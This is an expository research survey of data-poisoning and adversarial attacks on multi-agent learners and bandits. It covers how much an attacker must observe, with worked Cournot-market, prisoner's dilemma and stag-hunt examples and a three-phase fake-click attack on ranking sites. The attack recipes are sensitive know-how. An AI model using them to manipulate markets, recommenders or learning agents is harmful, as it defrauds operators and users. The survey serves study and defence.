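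In the prisoners' game, a prisoner always loses exactly 1 less by informing than by staying silent, so every silent round adds 1 to its regret. Di and Gu's guarantee keeps regret sublinear if the attacker's budget is sublinear and the learner knows a limit on it. A prisoner with this defence would therefore stay silent in a shrinking share of rounds, whereas Ma and colleagues' designer kept both prisoners silent in 98% of a million rounds. The designer needed little tampering because the prisoners soon stopped informing. A prisoner who allows for tampering keeps testing whether informing reduces its loss, and the designer has to tamper each time. If both prisoners had the defence, they would end up informing on each other and losing 4 each, instead of the 2 each they lose when the designer steers them into silence.

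Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, defend all the players at once. In their model, the tampering comes after the players have set their strategies and can depend on anything, but a budget limits its total amount. If that budget grows sublinearly with the number of rounds, the players' average play still approaches a correlated equilibrium of the true game. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by swapping one of its actions for another.

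Tsuchiya and colleagues' guarantee doesn't contradict the attacks, because it doesn't extend to players who see only their own payoffs. Their players see, each round, the payoff every action would have given on average, not just the payoff of the action they took. To keep such prisoners silent, the designer would have to misreport the loss from informing as 2.5 instead of 1 in every round, a change of 1.5 per prisoner. With bandit feedback, nobody sees that number unless somebody informs, so the designer usually doesn't have to change any payoffs.

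### Does planning for the worst waste performance?

An algorithm designed for an all-seeing attacker may do worse when nobody attacks. For example, Ding and colleagues' algorithm, which doesn't require the attacker's budget as an input, has a regret bound that grows as $T^{3/4}$ even with no attack, while an ordinary algorithm's grows as $\sqrt{T}$. With ten features per action and a million rounds, the bounds are about 100,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

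That loss isn't inherent in assuming the stronger attacker. He and colleagues' algorithm faces an attacker who also sees the action and the payoff before tampering, and without an attack it matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. (Ding and colleagues' algorithm does protect against something extra, since their attacker can falsify the description of the actions instead of the rewards.)

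Planning for too large a budget is more clearly wasteful, because Xu and colleagues' regret bound depends on the budget the designer planned for, whether or not an attacker uses it. With ten arms and a million rounds, planning for a budget of 10,000 adds about 100,000 to a bound that would otherwise be about 4,800. Wei and colleagues describe the same trade-off, although their attacker is history-only.

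A designer who doesn't know the attacker's budget must still choose between low regret when there is no attack and robustness to large attacks. He et al. prove that any algorithm with near-optimal regret in the absence of an attack can fail completely against an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's action, once the attacker's budget exceeds roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, or 1,000 over a million rounds. An algorithm that accepts more regret when there is no attack might withstand larger budgets.

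Tsuchiya and colleagues call worst-case guarantees potentially "very pessimistic" and try to make regret depend on what actually happens. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' regret stays below a constant if everyone follows the algorithm and nobody tampers with the payoffs, and it rises with the amount of deviation or tampering. An older method switches to a defensive algorithm when an opponent deviates, after which its guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T}$ even if the deviation was brief.

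Defenders of the worst-case view can also argue that attackers learn more over time. An algorithm may run for years, and in that time employees leave, rivals buy the same software and anyone can test how it responds. The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for transit tickets and door locks, came out in the mid-1990s with a secret cipher. By 2008, researchers had reconstructed the cipher, partly by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope. The assumption that attackers didn't know the cipher would have held for more than a decade, then failed for every card in use.

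This reply works better for the assumption that attackers know how players behave than for the assumption that they see every action. An attacker who has worked out how every bidding tool on an ad exchange behaves still doesn't see the bids in the current auction. If the tools randomise, the attacker can't work out those bids from the software and needs access to the exchange itself.

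## The view that most attackers see much less

An operator sees every player's actions because it calculates their payoffs, but few other attackers are in that position. Each of the three firms on the marketplace knows only its own output and profit and the weekly price, and so does a hacker who has broken into its software. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) describes wind farms in which each turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it. An attacker who controlled one turbine would know its setting and power output, but not how the others are set. On this view, we learn little about most potential attackers from research that lets every attacker see the joint action.

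An outsider could try to obtain the full view, but that would already be a serious breach. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue this about policy weights, the trained numbers that determine how an agent acts. They say that stealing the weights "can itself be considered a successful attack", because they are valuable property. The argument extends to actions wherever players keep them secret. Someone who could read every sealed bid in a first-price auction before it closed could simply bid a cent more than the highest rival, without poisoning anybody's payoffs. A live view of actions is also harder to keep than stolen weights, because an after-the-action attacker needs every round's actions before the payoffs go out, while a thief needs to get the weights only once. An attacker who had only last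 month's bids would be a history-only attacker.

The argument fails where actions are public. If the players are shops that post their prices online, anyone can collect the joint action.

### Disrupting a team without seeing its actions

Andam and colleagues compare eight earlier attacks on teams of cooperating agents. All eight attackers see the agents' observations, actions and rewards, and five of them can also read the policy weights. Liu and Lai's attacker, who sets the players' rewards, is one of the three who can't read the weights.

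The attacker in Andam and colleagues acts after training, when the agents' policies no longer change. It sees what the agents observe, but no actions, rewards or weights. It adds a small error, up to a limit $\epsilon$, to each number in those observations.

Their Align attack exploits the fact that teammates usually see related things. If two agents are chasing the same target, one agent's observation helps to predict the other's. The attacker first watches without interfering and trains a neural network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of the rest, $o_{-i}$. For $n$ agents, the network's error is

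$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(o_{-i}) - o_i\bigr)^2$$

The attacker then looks for the small changes that make this error as large as possible and adds them to the observations. The agents disagree about where the target is, so they go to different places. The attacker doesn't need to know how the agents turn observations into actions.

The Hadamard attack also doesn't use the observations. Suppose two agents have to catch an object together. An attacker who can't see the object can still shift one agent's reading of the object's position sideways and the other's upwards. Andam and colleagues extend this to more agents and longer observations using Hadamard matrices, grids of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. With three agents and four numbers per observation, the errors could be $\epsilon$ times (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1).

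They tested both attacks on 22 tasks from three benchmarks. In ten tasks, agents gather food on a grid. In six, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and the other six are StarCraft battles with teams of 5, 10 or 27. They compared both attacks with the most harmful of several kinds of random noise, and with an attacker who has the policy weights, which gives an estimate of the most damage possible. The Align attack worked consistently in all six battles, while the Hadamard attack did little better than random noise in several of them. But Hadamard matched or beat Align in most of the food tasks where agents saw only their surroundings, and it did better in the warehouse when the robots' view was narrowest. The Align attack's predictor is harder to train when the agents' observations overlap less.

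A thousand samples were enough to train the predictor, compared with millions for earlier methods, and 100,000 brought no further gain. Some teams still finished their tasks but took much longer. In one food task that required all the agents to cooperate, episodes were 11% longer when $\epsilon$ was 0.1 and 227% longer when it was 0.5.

Even an attacker who sees nothing may be able to alter many agents' inputs. The Align attack stayed strong when it altered the inputs of at least half the team. Someone who can rewrite the sensor readings of half the robots in a warehouse must either run the warehouse or have broken into its systems, so this attack also assumes a serious breach. Andam and colleagues say that fewer assumptions generally make an attack more plausible. That is true when one attacker needs everything another needs and more, but it doesn't settle whether an attacker who sees every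 action and changes one player's payoff is more plausible than one who sees no actions and changes every robot's inputs.

The attacker in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) has the opposite combination of access. It alters only some of the messages that one agent receives, but it knows the whole system, including the weights. The paper assumes this knowledge in order to explore the worst case, which is the previous view's argument.

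### An opponent in the dark

An attacker can also act through its own agents. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies a chase in which the attacker controls the prey and the victim controls slower predators. The attacker trains its prey by playing repeatedly against the victim's fixed policy. Earlier work on such attacks assumed that the attacker sees the whole field. In SUB-PLAY, some predators may be hidden from the attacker by chance, distance or a forest.

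The attacker splits the problem by how many predators a prey can see. Against three predators there are four cases, from none visible to all three, and each prey learns a separate policy for each case. Some cases come up rarely, so the attacker also trains each policy on experience from neighbouring cases. During the attack, each prey counts the predators it can see and uses the matching policy.

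The predators performed far worse against prey trained this way. Ma, Dai and colleagues measure the victim's performance by how often the predators catch the prey and how often they collide with it. Compared with a chase against prey that move in straight lines, performance fell to about 52% when predators were hidden at random, 56% when distance hid them and 59% when the forest did. Straight-moving prey are easy to catch, so part of the fall comes from facing better opponents.

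The attack also worked when the prey couldn't see the predators at all. The table gives the share of episodes in which the predators caught the prey, for two training algorithms and one of the three ways of sharing experience between cases.

| Chance that a predator is hidden | Caught, with DDPG | Caught, with MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 63% |
| 25% | 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 48% | 58% |
| 75% | 50% | 59% |
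| 100% | 54% | 64% |

When the attacker could see none of the predators, it did five percentage points worse with one algorithm and one point worse with the other. With both, the prey did best when some of the predators were hidden. This is partly because the trained prey run to the edge of the map at full speed and try to stay there, which requires little information about the predators. The attacker had also learned a lot about this particular victim during training. If the victim kept learning, the attacker might need a better view during the chase.

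### A rival that sees only its own payoffs

Shah and Marden study a repeated game in which every player, including the deviant, sees only its own actions and payoffs. Researchers call learning under this restriction "completely uncoupled". The other players follow a known algorithm that, in a broad class of games, leads players to the joint action with the highest total payoff.

In this algorithm, each player is either "content" or "discontent". A content player repeats its current action and very rarely tries another. If its payoff changes, it almost always becomes discontent. A discontent player picks actions at random. After each one, it becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is the payoff it just received, between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, so a higher payoff makes it more likely to become content. The group settles only if all the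 players become content at once. The probability of this is the product of their individual probabilities, so the exponents add up and the group is most likely to settle on the actions with the highest total payoff.

In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, where higher payoffs are better, two silent prisoners get 0.5 each and two informers get 0.2 each. If only one informs, the informer gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the chance that the prisoners settle is 1% in a round where both stay silent and 0.4% in a round where only the first informs. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the advantage of mutual silence grows, and in the long run both prisoners stay silent nearly all the time.

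One faulty player can undo this. If a player chooses at random in every round, the others never settle. If one prisoner always stays silent, the other learns to inform, since informing gives a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled algorithm can cope with such a player in every game. Their proof uses two three-player games in which the third player is stuck on one action. In both, the first player gets 0 from action A and 0.1 from action B, whatever the second player does. In one game, A lets the second player earn 0.9, so A is better for the group. In the other, the second player cannot earn that 0.9, so B is better. The first player sees the same payoffs in both games, so any algorithm that uses only its own payoffs must behave the same way in both and fail in one of them.

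A deviant can also act in its own interest by running the same algorithm as everyone else but feeding its own copy false payoffs. The algorithm then maximises a total that includes those false payoffs.

| Deviant, other prisoner | True payoffs | Payoff the deviant feeds in | Total the algorithm maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent, silent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| silent, informs | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
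| informs, silent | 0.8, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| informs, informs | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The players settle on the outcome where the deviant informs and the other stays silent, and the deviant gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. This is payoff poisoning by a player against its own software, much like the firm in Kolumbus and Nisan's market that declares a false cost to its agent. It works against any completely uncoupled algorithm that reliably maximises the total payoff, so for every such algorithm there is some game where a player gains by deviating from it.

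The deviant can always get its own best outcome against the content-and-discontent algorithm. It keeps its action when its payoff is at the maximum. Otherwise it soon becomes discontent and starts choosing at random, which disrupts the others' payoffs and makes them search again. To set up this rule, the deviant has to know the number of players, its highest possible payoff, the smallest gap between its payoffs, and which algorithm the others use.

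The victims here are not no-regret learners. The silent prisoner gets nothing each round when informing would have earned it 0.2, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A no-regret learner would start informing. Shah and Marden's result shows that a player who sees very little can exploit one family of algorithms, but not the family that the game redesign attack of Ma, Wu and Zhu targets.

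### Attackers who act first and then leave

Attacks on single learners can work with even less feedback. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy introduced "observation-free" attacks on bandit algorithms in 2021. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) extends the idea to websites that use users' clicks to learn which items to show. The attackers are a group of users who want the site to recommend certain items. They see the list on their screen but nobody else's clicks.

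The algorithm gives each item a score, which is its click rate so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\hat{w}_a + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{N_a}}$$

Here $\hat{w}_a$ is the item's click rate, $N_a$ is the number of times users have examined it, $t$ is the round and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The site shows the items with the highest scores. The attack has three phases.

1. The attackers click on nothing. Every item's click rate is zero and its bonus shrinks, until all the scores are below a chosen threshold.
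2. They click on the target items, one at a time, until the scores of those items are above the threshold.
3. They leave. Ordinary users click on the target items often enough to keep them above the threshold. The site no longer shows the other items, so it never discovers that users would like them more.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this over 500,000 rounds with ten films from the MovieLens dataset, three of them on each list. The attack took 11,265 rounds against one common algorithm and 12,811 against another, both under 3% of the total. The number of attack rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the game. Clicking on the targets from the start, for the same number of rounds, did not cause lasting damage.

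The attackers need a lot of control to make up for seeing so little. They have to supply all the feedback for about the first 11,000 rounds, before any genuine user has clicked on anything. Each of the ten films has to appear about 3,000 times without a click. The attackers also have to know roughly how long the game will last, how the algorithm calculates its scores and a lower limit on how much ordinary users like the targets. This seems much less realistic on a busy site with an established audience than on one that has just opened.

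Someone who controlled the first payoffs a new bidding tool received could try the same thing in a game. It would work best against a tool that stops playing actions with low scores. EXP3.P keeps playing every action occasionally, so it would eventually detect that the rejected actions have higher payoffs.

Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks*, study several learners who are like radios that each need a free channel. If two choose the same channel, both get nothing. An attacker can also jam a channel so that anyone using it gets nothing, and a player can't tell jamming from a collision. They call this a strong adversary, where "strong" refers to what the attacker can do. Their model describes the attacker by the list of channels it jams in each round and doesn't require it to see who is using them.

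Earlier algorithms for this problem set aside short periods in which the players work out who should use which channel. An attacker who jams channels during those periods can make the players settle on a bad arrangement and keep it for the much longer period that follows. The number of rounds the attacker must jam grows only with the logarithm of the length of the game. The attacker needs to know when these short periods occur, which it can learn from the published algorithm.

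Magesh and Veeravalli protect the players by letting them exchange one-bit messages at certain times. The players use a version of the content-and-discontent algorithm, and each learns from the messages whether everyone is content. Total regret then grows as the sum of two terms, the number of rounds in which the attacker jams anything and a term slightly larger than the logarithm of the total number of rounds. This assumes the attacker cannot interfere with the messages.

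### Compromised insiders

A compromised device can sometimes see a lot. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, a central controller plans an action for every agent in a team, and the compromised agents see the whole plan before they replace their own parts of it. They have more information than the controller, which never finds out which agents are compromised or what they actually did. The paper also considers a "blind" attacker who has to choose before seeing the current plan.

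What an insider sees depends on how the system shares its plans. If the controller sent each agent only its own instruction, a compromised agent would see little of the joint action, although several compromised agents could still pool what they received.

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model by sending updates to a server, which combines them. Researchers often distinguish an attacker who sees every device's update from one who sees only the updates of the devices it controls. The second attacker can still estimate the average honest update from its own devices if their data resemble everyone else's. That condition is less likely to hold in a game. If the three firms on the marketplace have different costs, one firm's output is a poor guide to what the others will produce.

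### Does steering need more sight?

The usual reply to this view is that attackers with little access can only cause damage. The Align and Hadamard attacks lower a team's performance without controlling what the team does instead. The prey in SUB-PLAY only try to escape. Shah and Marden say that a player who is stuck on one action or chooses at random can't in general steer the others to a particular outcome.

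Attacks that steer a learner to a chosen action have often relied on seeing what it does. The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) doesn't know the losses in advance or which algorithm the learner uses, only how fast the learner's regret grows. It makes up for this by seeing the learner's action and loss in every round before it changes the loss. The attacker in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) doesn't know in advance how good the arms are. It compensates by watching the learner's choices and rewards, and it attacks by secretly swapping the chosen arm for another.

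The reply is too strong as a general rule, because the ranking attackers and the self-interested deviant both steer the outcome. The ranking attackers choose which films the site will recommend, as long as ordinary users like those films a little. The deviant in the prisoner's dilemma could choose among all four outcomes if it didn't care about its own payoff. Each outcome gives it a different payoff, so it can infer the joint action and could feed its algorithm a high number for whichever outcome it wanted.

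These attackers make up for seeing less by knowing how their victims learn. The ranking attack relies on the formula for the scores, and the deviant relies on the other players maximising the total payoff. Ma, Wu and Zhu's designer needs to know much less about how its victims learn, but it has to apply the right payoffs to each joint action.

A rival also lacks the designer's power over other players' payoffs. It can change which action is best for a no-regret competitor, as the overproducing firm does in Kolumbus and Nisan's market. But it can't make a no-regret prisoner stay silent when informing always gives the prisoner a higher payoff, even if it sees every player's actions.

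## Whether the attacker needs everyone's actions or only a signal

The numbers an attack uses to calculate its changes may contain much less information than everyone's actions. Yao and colleagues, for example, define their single-player attack in terms of the current joint action, but in the Cournot market the attack requires very little of that information.

### Misleading one player

The attacker chooses a victim, player $k$, and a shift, $\delta$. It wants the victim to settle on an action that is lower than its true best response by $\delta$. Before play begins, it works out a false payoff function for the victim:

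$$\tilde u_k(x_k, x_{-k}) = u_k(x_k + \delta,\; x_{-k}) + \Delta(x_{-k})$$

Here $x_k$ is the victim's action and $x_{-k}$ is everyone else's actions. The first term is the shifted payoff. If the shift is 8 crates, a firm that makes 37 crates sees the profit it would have earned from 45. A firm whose best output is 45 therefore concludes that its best output is 37.

The shifted payoff alone would be expensive. After settling on 37, the firm would see the profit from 45 every week, which is more than it earned, and the attacker would have to add the difference for as long as the game lasted. The second term, the offset, removes that difference:

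$$\Delta(x_{-k}) = u_k(BR_k - \delta,\; x_{-k}) - u_k(BR_k,\; x_{-k})$$

$BR_k$ is the victim's true best response to the other players' actions. The offset lowers every payoff the victim could see in that round by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. But it makes the false payoff equal the true one at the victim's new best response, so the attacker doesn't have to change the payoff there.

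During play, the attacker observes the joint action, computes the victim's true and false payoffs, and adds the difference to the payoff the victim sees. The attacker needs to know the victim's full payoff function, but not any other player's.

The other players receive their true payoffs, but they still change their behaviour because those payoffs depend on the victim's actions, which have changed.

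Yao and colleagues prove that the attack works in strongly monotone games, which have exactly one Nash equilibrium. The false game must also be strongly monotone, or the players might not settle. Any shift meets this requirement in Cournot competition, but in a Tullock contest, where players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, the largest shift the proof allows shrinks as the number of players grows.

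The expected total of the changes grows no faster than

$$T^{\,1 - \frac{p\alpha}{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how fast the players learn. Their distance from equilibrium shrinks as $t^{-\alpha}$, and $p$ is the power used in averaging that distance, so $p = 2$ means the mean squared distance. The fastest algorithms have $\alpha = 1/4$ and $p = 2$, which gives $T^{5/6}$.

The proof considers two cases in each round. Usually the players are near the new equilibrium and the change is small, but occasionally they are far away, and then the proof assumes the largest possible change. Balancing the two cases gives a bound on the expected change that shrinks as $t^{-1/6}$ for the fastest algorithms, so it is a tenth as large in the millionth round as in the first.

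### Three firms

The example below follows from these definitions, but its numbers don't appear in the paper. Suppose the price is 10 minus 0.05 times the three firms' total output, each crate costs 1 to make, and the attacker chooses a shift of 8. At the original equilibrium, each firm makes 45 crates and the price is 3.25.

If the firms took turns to jump to their best responses, the attack would unfold like this:

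1. The victim's best output is 45, but its false payoffs make 37 look best, so it cuts back to 37.
2. The price rises. Each rival's best response to outputs of 37 and 45 is 49, so both rivals expand to 49.
3. The victim's true best response to two rivals at 49 is 41. Its false payoffs make 33 look best, so it cuts back again.
4. Each rival's best response to outputs of 33 and 49 is still 49, so nobody moves again.

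Learning algorithms would take many small steps instead of four large ones, but they would end up in the same place.

| | Victim | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the attack | 45 | 45 |
| Output after the attack | 33 | 49 |
| Profit before the attack | 101.25 | 101.25 |
| Profit after the attack | 80.85 | 120.05 |

Each rival gains 18.80 a week, so either one has a clear motive to be the attacker. The next table shows what the victim would see at different outputs once both rivals are at 49.

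| Victim's output | True profit | Attacker's change | Profit the victim sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 71.25 | +6.40 | 77.65 |
| 33 | 80.85 | 0 | 80.85 |
| 41 | 84.05 | −6.40 | 77.65 |
| 45 | 83.25 | −9.60 | 73.65 |

The victim could earn 3.20 more by making 41 crates instead of 33, but whenever it makes 41, its accounts show a lower profit than they do for 33. The accounts are accurate when it makes 33.

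With one victim, the attacker can choose how far the firms' outputs move but not in which direction. The victim cuts its output by three crates for every crate each rival adds. Yao and colleagues show that an attacker who can mislead every firm in a Cournot market can move the outputs in any direction. In this example, a shift of 30 for all three firms would bring each to 30 crates, the output of a cartel, and raise each firm's profit to 135.

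### Simulations with more firms

Yao and colleagues simulated the attack in markets with the same price formula and unit cost, but with 10, 50 and 100 firms. The firms' outputs kept approaching the original equilibrium without the attack, but stopped some distance from it under attack. This happened with two different learning algorithms and also when the firms had different costs.

The main text gives the shift as 10 and an appendix gives it as −10. The negative value makes more sense, since with ten firms a shift of 10 would require the victim to make about −1.8 crates. A shift of −10 makes the victim produce too much instead of too little. By the same derivation as above, the victim's output in the ten-firm market rises from 16.4 to 34.5, and each rival's falls from 16.4 to 14.5. The victim's profit nearly doubles, from 13.4 to 25.1, because its rivals produce less, much as they do in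 response to the overproducing firm in Kolumbus and Nisan's market. The firms' combined profit falls from about 134 to 120, which fits the lower welfare the appendix reports.

With the faster algorithm, the simulated outputs moved less in larger markets. In the derivation, each rival's output also falls less in a larger market, by 1.8 crates with ten firms and 0.2 with 100. But rivals in a larger market produce less to begin with, and each loses about 21% of its profit in either case.

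The attacks were sizable in absolute terms. When ten firms with equal costs used the slowest learning setting, the changes totaled roughly 400,000 over about 17,500 rounds, or more than 20 per round, in a market where a firm's equilibrium profit is 13.4.

### The price is enough

In the three-firm example, the attacker's change simplifies to

$$c = 8 \times (\text{price} - 1 - 0.05 \times \text{victim's output} - 0.8)$$

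This is 8 × (3.25 − 1 − 2.25 − 0.8) = −6.4 at the old equilibrium and 8 × (3.45 − 1 − 1.65 − 0.8) = 0 at the new one. The rivals' outputs don't appear separately because they affect the victim only through the price. An attacker who knows the price formula and the victim's costs therefore needs only this week's price and the victim's output.

The attacker doesn't even need a separate report of the price. If the victim makes 33 crates and earns a profit of 80.85, it earned 2.45 on each crate, so with a cost of 1 per crate the price was 3.45. Someone who had broken into the victim's accounting software would have both its output and its profit, and could run the attack as if they saw all three outputs.

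Writing the price in terms of the outputs shows how the attack works:

$$c = -0.8 \times \text{victim's output} + (65.6 - 0.4 \times \text{rivals' total output})$$

The first part charges the victim 0.8 per crate, so it behaves as if a crate cost 1.80 to make instead of 1. In a market where one firm really has that cost, the equilibrium outputs are 33, 49 and 49. The part in brackets is a refund. It doesn't depend on the victim's own output that week, so it gives the victim no reason to make more or less. It serves only to cancel the charge once the firms have settled. With the rivals at 49 each, the refund is 26.4, which equals the charge on the victim's 33 crates (0.8 × 33).

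The attacker does all the steering through the charge, which depends only on the victim's output. Information about the rivals only helps the attacker keep the changes small.

This suggests an attack that needs even less information. The attacker could charge the victim 0.8 for each crate it makes this week and refund 0.8 times its average weekly output so far. As the victim's output settles, it approaches the average, and the net change to the victim's payoff approaches zero. The attacker wouldn't need to know the price, the rivals' outputs or the victim's costs. Yao and colleagues don't prove that this works. Their theorem covers only a fixed false payoff function, and this refund changes over time. But a refund that is the same for every action shouldn't affect a learner that compares the results of its own actions. The reasoning should also apply to other strongly monotone games, because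 adding a constant charge per unit of action keeps a game strongly monotone.

An attacker with this little information couldn't calculate in advance where the firms would end up, but it could still watch the victim's output and adjust the charge until it got the result it wanted.

The price formula also gives a lower estimate of the total change the attacker makes than the general theorem does. The change in each round is proportional to the gap between the victim's output and its false best response. With the fastest algorithms, that gap shrinks on average as $t^{-1/4}$, so the total change grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{5/6}$.

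### A noisy signal

Suppose the attacker's reading of the victim's weekly profit is typically off by 10 in either direction. At an output of 33, the price it infers is off by about 0.30, and its change to the victim's payoff is off by about 2.4. This error doesn't shrink as the firms settle, so the total cost grows linearly with the number of weeks. The error adds about 24,000 over 10,000 weeks and about 240,000 over 100,000 weeks.

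If the errors average out to zero, the attack still steers the firms, because the victim only sees somewhat noisier profits. But the attacker can no longer claim that its tampering becomes negligible. The problem is worse when the victim produces little, because the attacker has to divide the error by the output. At 3 crates, an error of 10 in the profit becomes an error of about 27 in the change.

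The attacker can remove the noise by averaging, but it has to average the right quantity. Suppose it averages the price over past weeks and uses that average in the formula. The victim's output this week then no longer affects the price in the formula, so an extra crate costs the victim 0.4 instead of 0.8. The victim settles on 39 crates, its rivals settle on 47 each, and the attacker has to subtract 3.2 from the victim's profit every week.

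The attacker should instead use its readings to estimate the rivals' total output, average those estimates, and calculate the refund from the average. The charge should still depend on this week's output. If the attacker averages over all the weeks so far, the error from noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The average also includes early weeks when the rivals were producing different amounts, but the effect of those weeks fades too. The total cost therefore grows sublinearly again. A price report that arrives a week late would also be enough, for the same reason.

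Averaging can't help with errors about the victim's own output. The charge makes this week's payoff depend on this week's action, and last week's output is little help in estimating the small random variation the learner is trying now. If the attacker typically misreads the output by one crate, the charge is off by 0.8 every week, and the total grows linearly however long the attacker watches. The attacker therefore needs to observe the victim accurately but can observe the other players less accurately.

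### When a total isn't enough

Cournot competition is a favourable case for an attacker who sees only a signal, because the victim's payoff depends on the others' actions only through their total output. In a Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning likewise depends on the others only through their total effort. But if the player learns only whether it won, not its chance of winning, the outcome is a very noisy signal of that total.

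In an auction, the total of the bids is nearly useless to an attacker. Bids of 10, 6 and 2 have the same total as bids of 10, 4 and 4, but in a second-price auction the winner pays 6 in the first case and 4 in the second.

The victim's own payoff can also reveal too little. Suppose a bidder values an ad at 10, bids 8 and loses. The bidder earns nothing whether the highest rival bid was 9 or 12. An attacker using the shifted payoff with a shift of 1.5 has to report what a bid of 9.5 would have earned, which is 1 in the first case and nothing in the second. An attacker who sees only the bidder's account can't tell which to report, but the auctioneer can.

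In other systems, the attacker needs even more detail. In the wind farms that Shah and Marden describe, a turbine's output depends on which other turbines are upwind of it and how each of them is set. The total of all the settings leaves out most of this information. If the settings vary continuously and the turbines' learning converges, the attacker could still charge the victim for its own setting and give it a refund based on its past settings, but it would have less control over how the other turbines responded.

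### Steering with payments

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that can only add to the players' payoffs. The mediator knows the game and an upper bound on the players' regret, and it wants them to play a particular equilibrium of the game.

Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Two hunters who both choose stag get 1 each. A hunter who chooses hare gets 0.5 whatever the other does, and one who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing hare, and learners can easily get stuck there. The mediator makes two payments:

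- It pays a small bonus to any hunter who chooses stag.
- It pays a further 1 to a hunter who chooses stag when the other doesn't.

Choosing stag now earns 1 plus the bonus in every case, while choosing hare earns 0.5. No-regret learners therefore come to choose stag, and once both do, the mediator pays only the bonus.

The mediator makes the bonus smaller for longer games. If the game lasts $T = 10^6$ rounds and each hunter's regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the recommended bonus is about 0.09. This guarantees that the average payment to each hunter is at most about 0.18 per round and that the hunters miss the target in at most about 9% of rounds. In general, the average payment and the distance from the target shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, so the total paid grows as $T^{3/4}$.

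With more players, the further payment goes to anyone who plays their part of the equilibrium when at least one other player doesn't. To pay a player, the mediator therefore needs to know only whether that player did their part and whether all the others did theirs, however many players and actions there are. It doesn't need to know which players deviated or what they did instead.

When a game has several moves, it helps to see the players' complete strategies and not only the moves they made. Someone watching a poker game sees the players' bets but not what they would have done against a different bet. Zhang and colleagues call it "full feedback" when the mediator sees the players' complete strategies, including their choices for situations that didn't arise, and "trajectory feedback" when it sees only what happened. The two are the same in a game where everyone moves once and simultaneously,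 because the list of actions is both the strategy and the outcome.

The proof that the difference matters uses a more complicated stag hunt with $n$ hunters, who face one of $n + 1$ equally likely situations. In $n$ of them, one hunter acts alone and earns 0.5 for hare and nothing for stag. In the last, the hunters choose one after another, starting from a random hunter. If anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything, but if all choose stag, they get 1 each. A hunter doesn't know which situation it is in.

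Suppose all the hunters currently choose hare. The mediator could pay hunters who choose stag when acting alone, but it would have to keep paying them after everyone had switched to stag. The only useful payment that would end once everyone switched goes to a hunter who starts a group hunt by choosing stag when the next hunter chooses hare. Each hunter starts only one in $n$ group hunts, so this payment must be more than $n/2$ to make up for all the hares the hunter gives up. With 100 hunters it would be over 50, in a game where nobody otherwise earns more than 1. A mediator who saw complete strategies would know what the other hunters would have chosen even if their turn never came, so it could spread the payments over many more rounds.

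Steering with trajectory feedback is therefore impossible in some games if each payment has a fixed limit. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds $T$, as $T^{1/8}$, steering is possible but slower than with full feedback, and the average payment and the distance from the target shrink as $T^{-1/8}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the total paid is about 178,000 with trajectory feedback and 32,000 with full feedback.

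An operator normally has trajectory feedback, which means it sees every bid and sale but not what a bidding program would have done in an auction that never took place, unless it also supplies the program. So in sequential games, seeing every player's actions gives only a partial view of their strategies.

### Attackers who don't know the game

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* compares three attackers who see the same things but differ in what else they know. Each sits between the agents and their environment, sees the state of the game, every action and every reward, and can change the actions and rewards. The "white-box" attacker knows the whole game. The "gray-box" attacker knows only which action it wants each agent to take in each state. The "black-box" attacker doesn't know these target actions and instead receives its own reward, which it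 tries to maximise.

Liu and Lai's gray-box attack is the simplest. If an agent takes its target action, the attacker does nothing. If the agent takes any other action, the attacker secretly replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of zero. The game then continues as if the agent had obeyed, but the agent sees that disobeying earned nothing. Each disobedient action adds at least $R_{\min}$ to the agent's regret, where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest expected reward for obeying. If each of $m$ agents has a total regret of at most $R(T)$, the expected total cost is therefore limited:

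$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le \frac{2m\,R(T)}{R_{\min}}$$

The cost is the number of actions the attacker replaces plus the total size of its changes to rewards. With two agents, each with a regret of 1,000 over a million steps, and an $R_{\min}$ of 0.5, the cost is at most 8,000.

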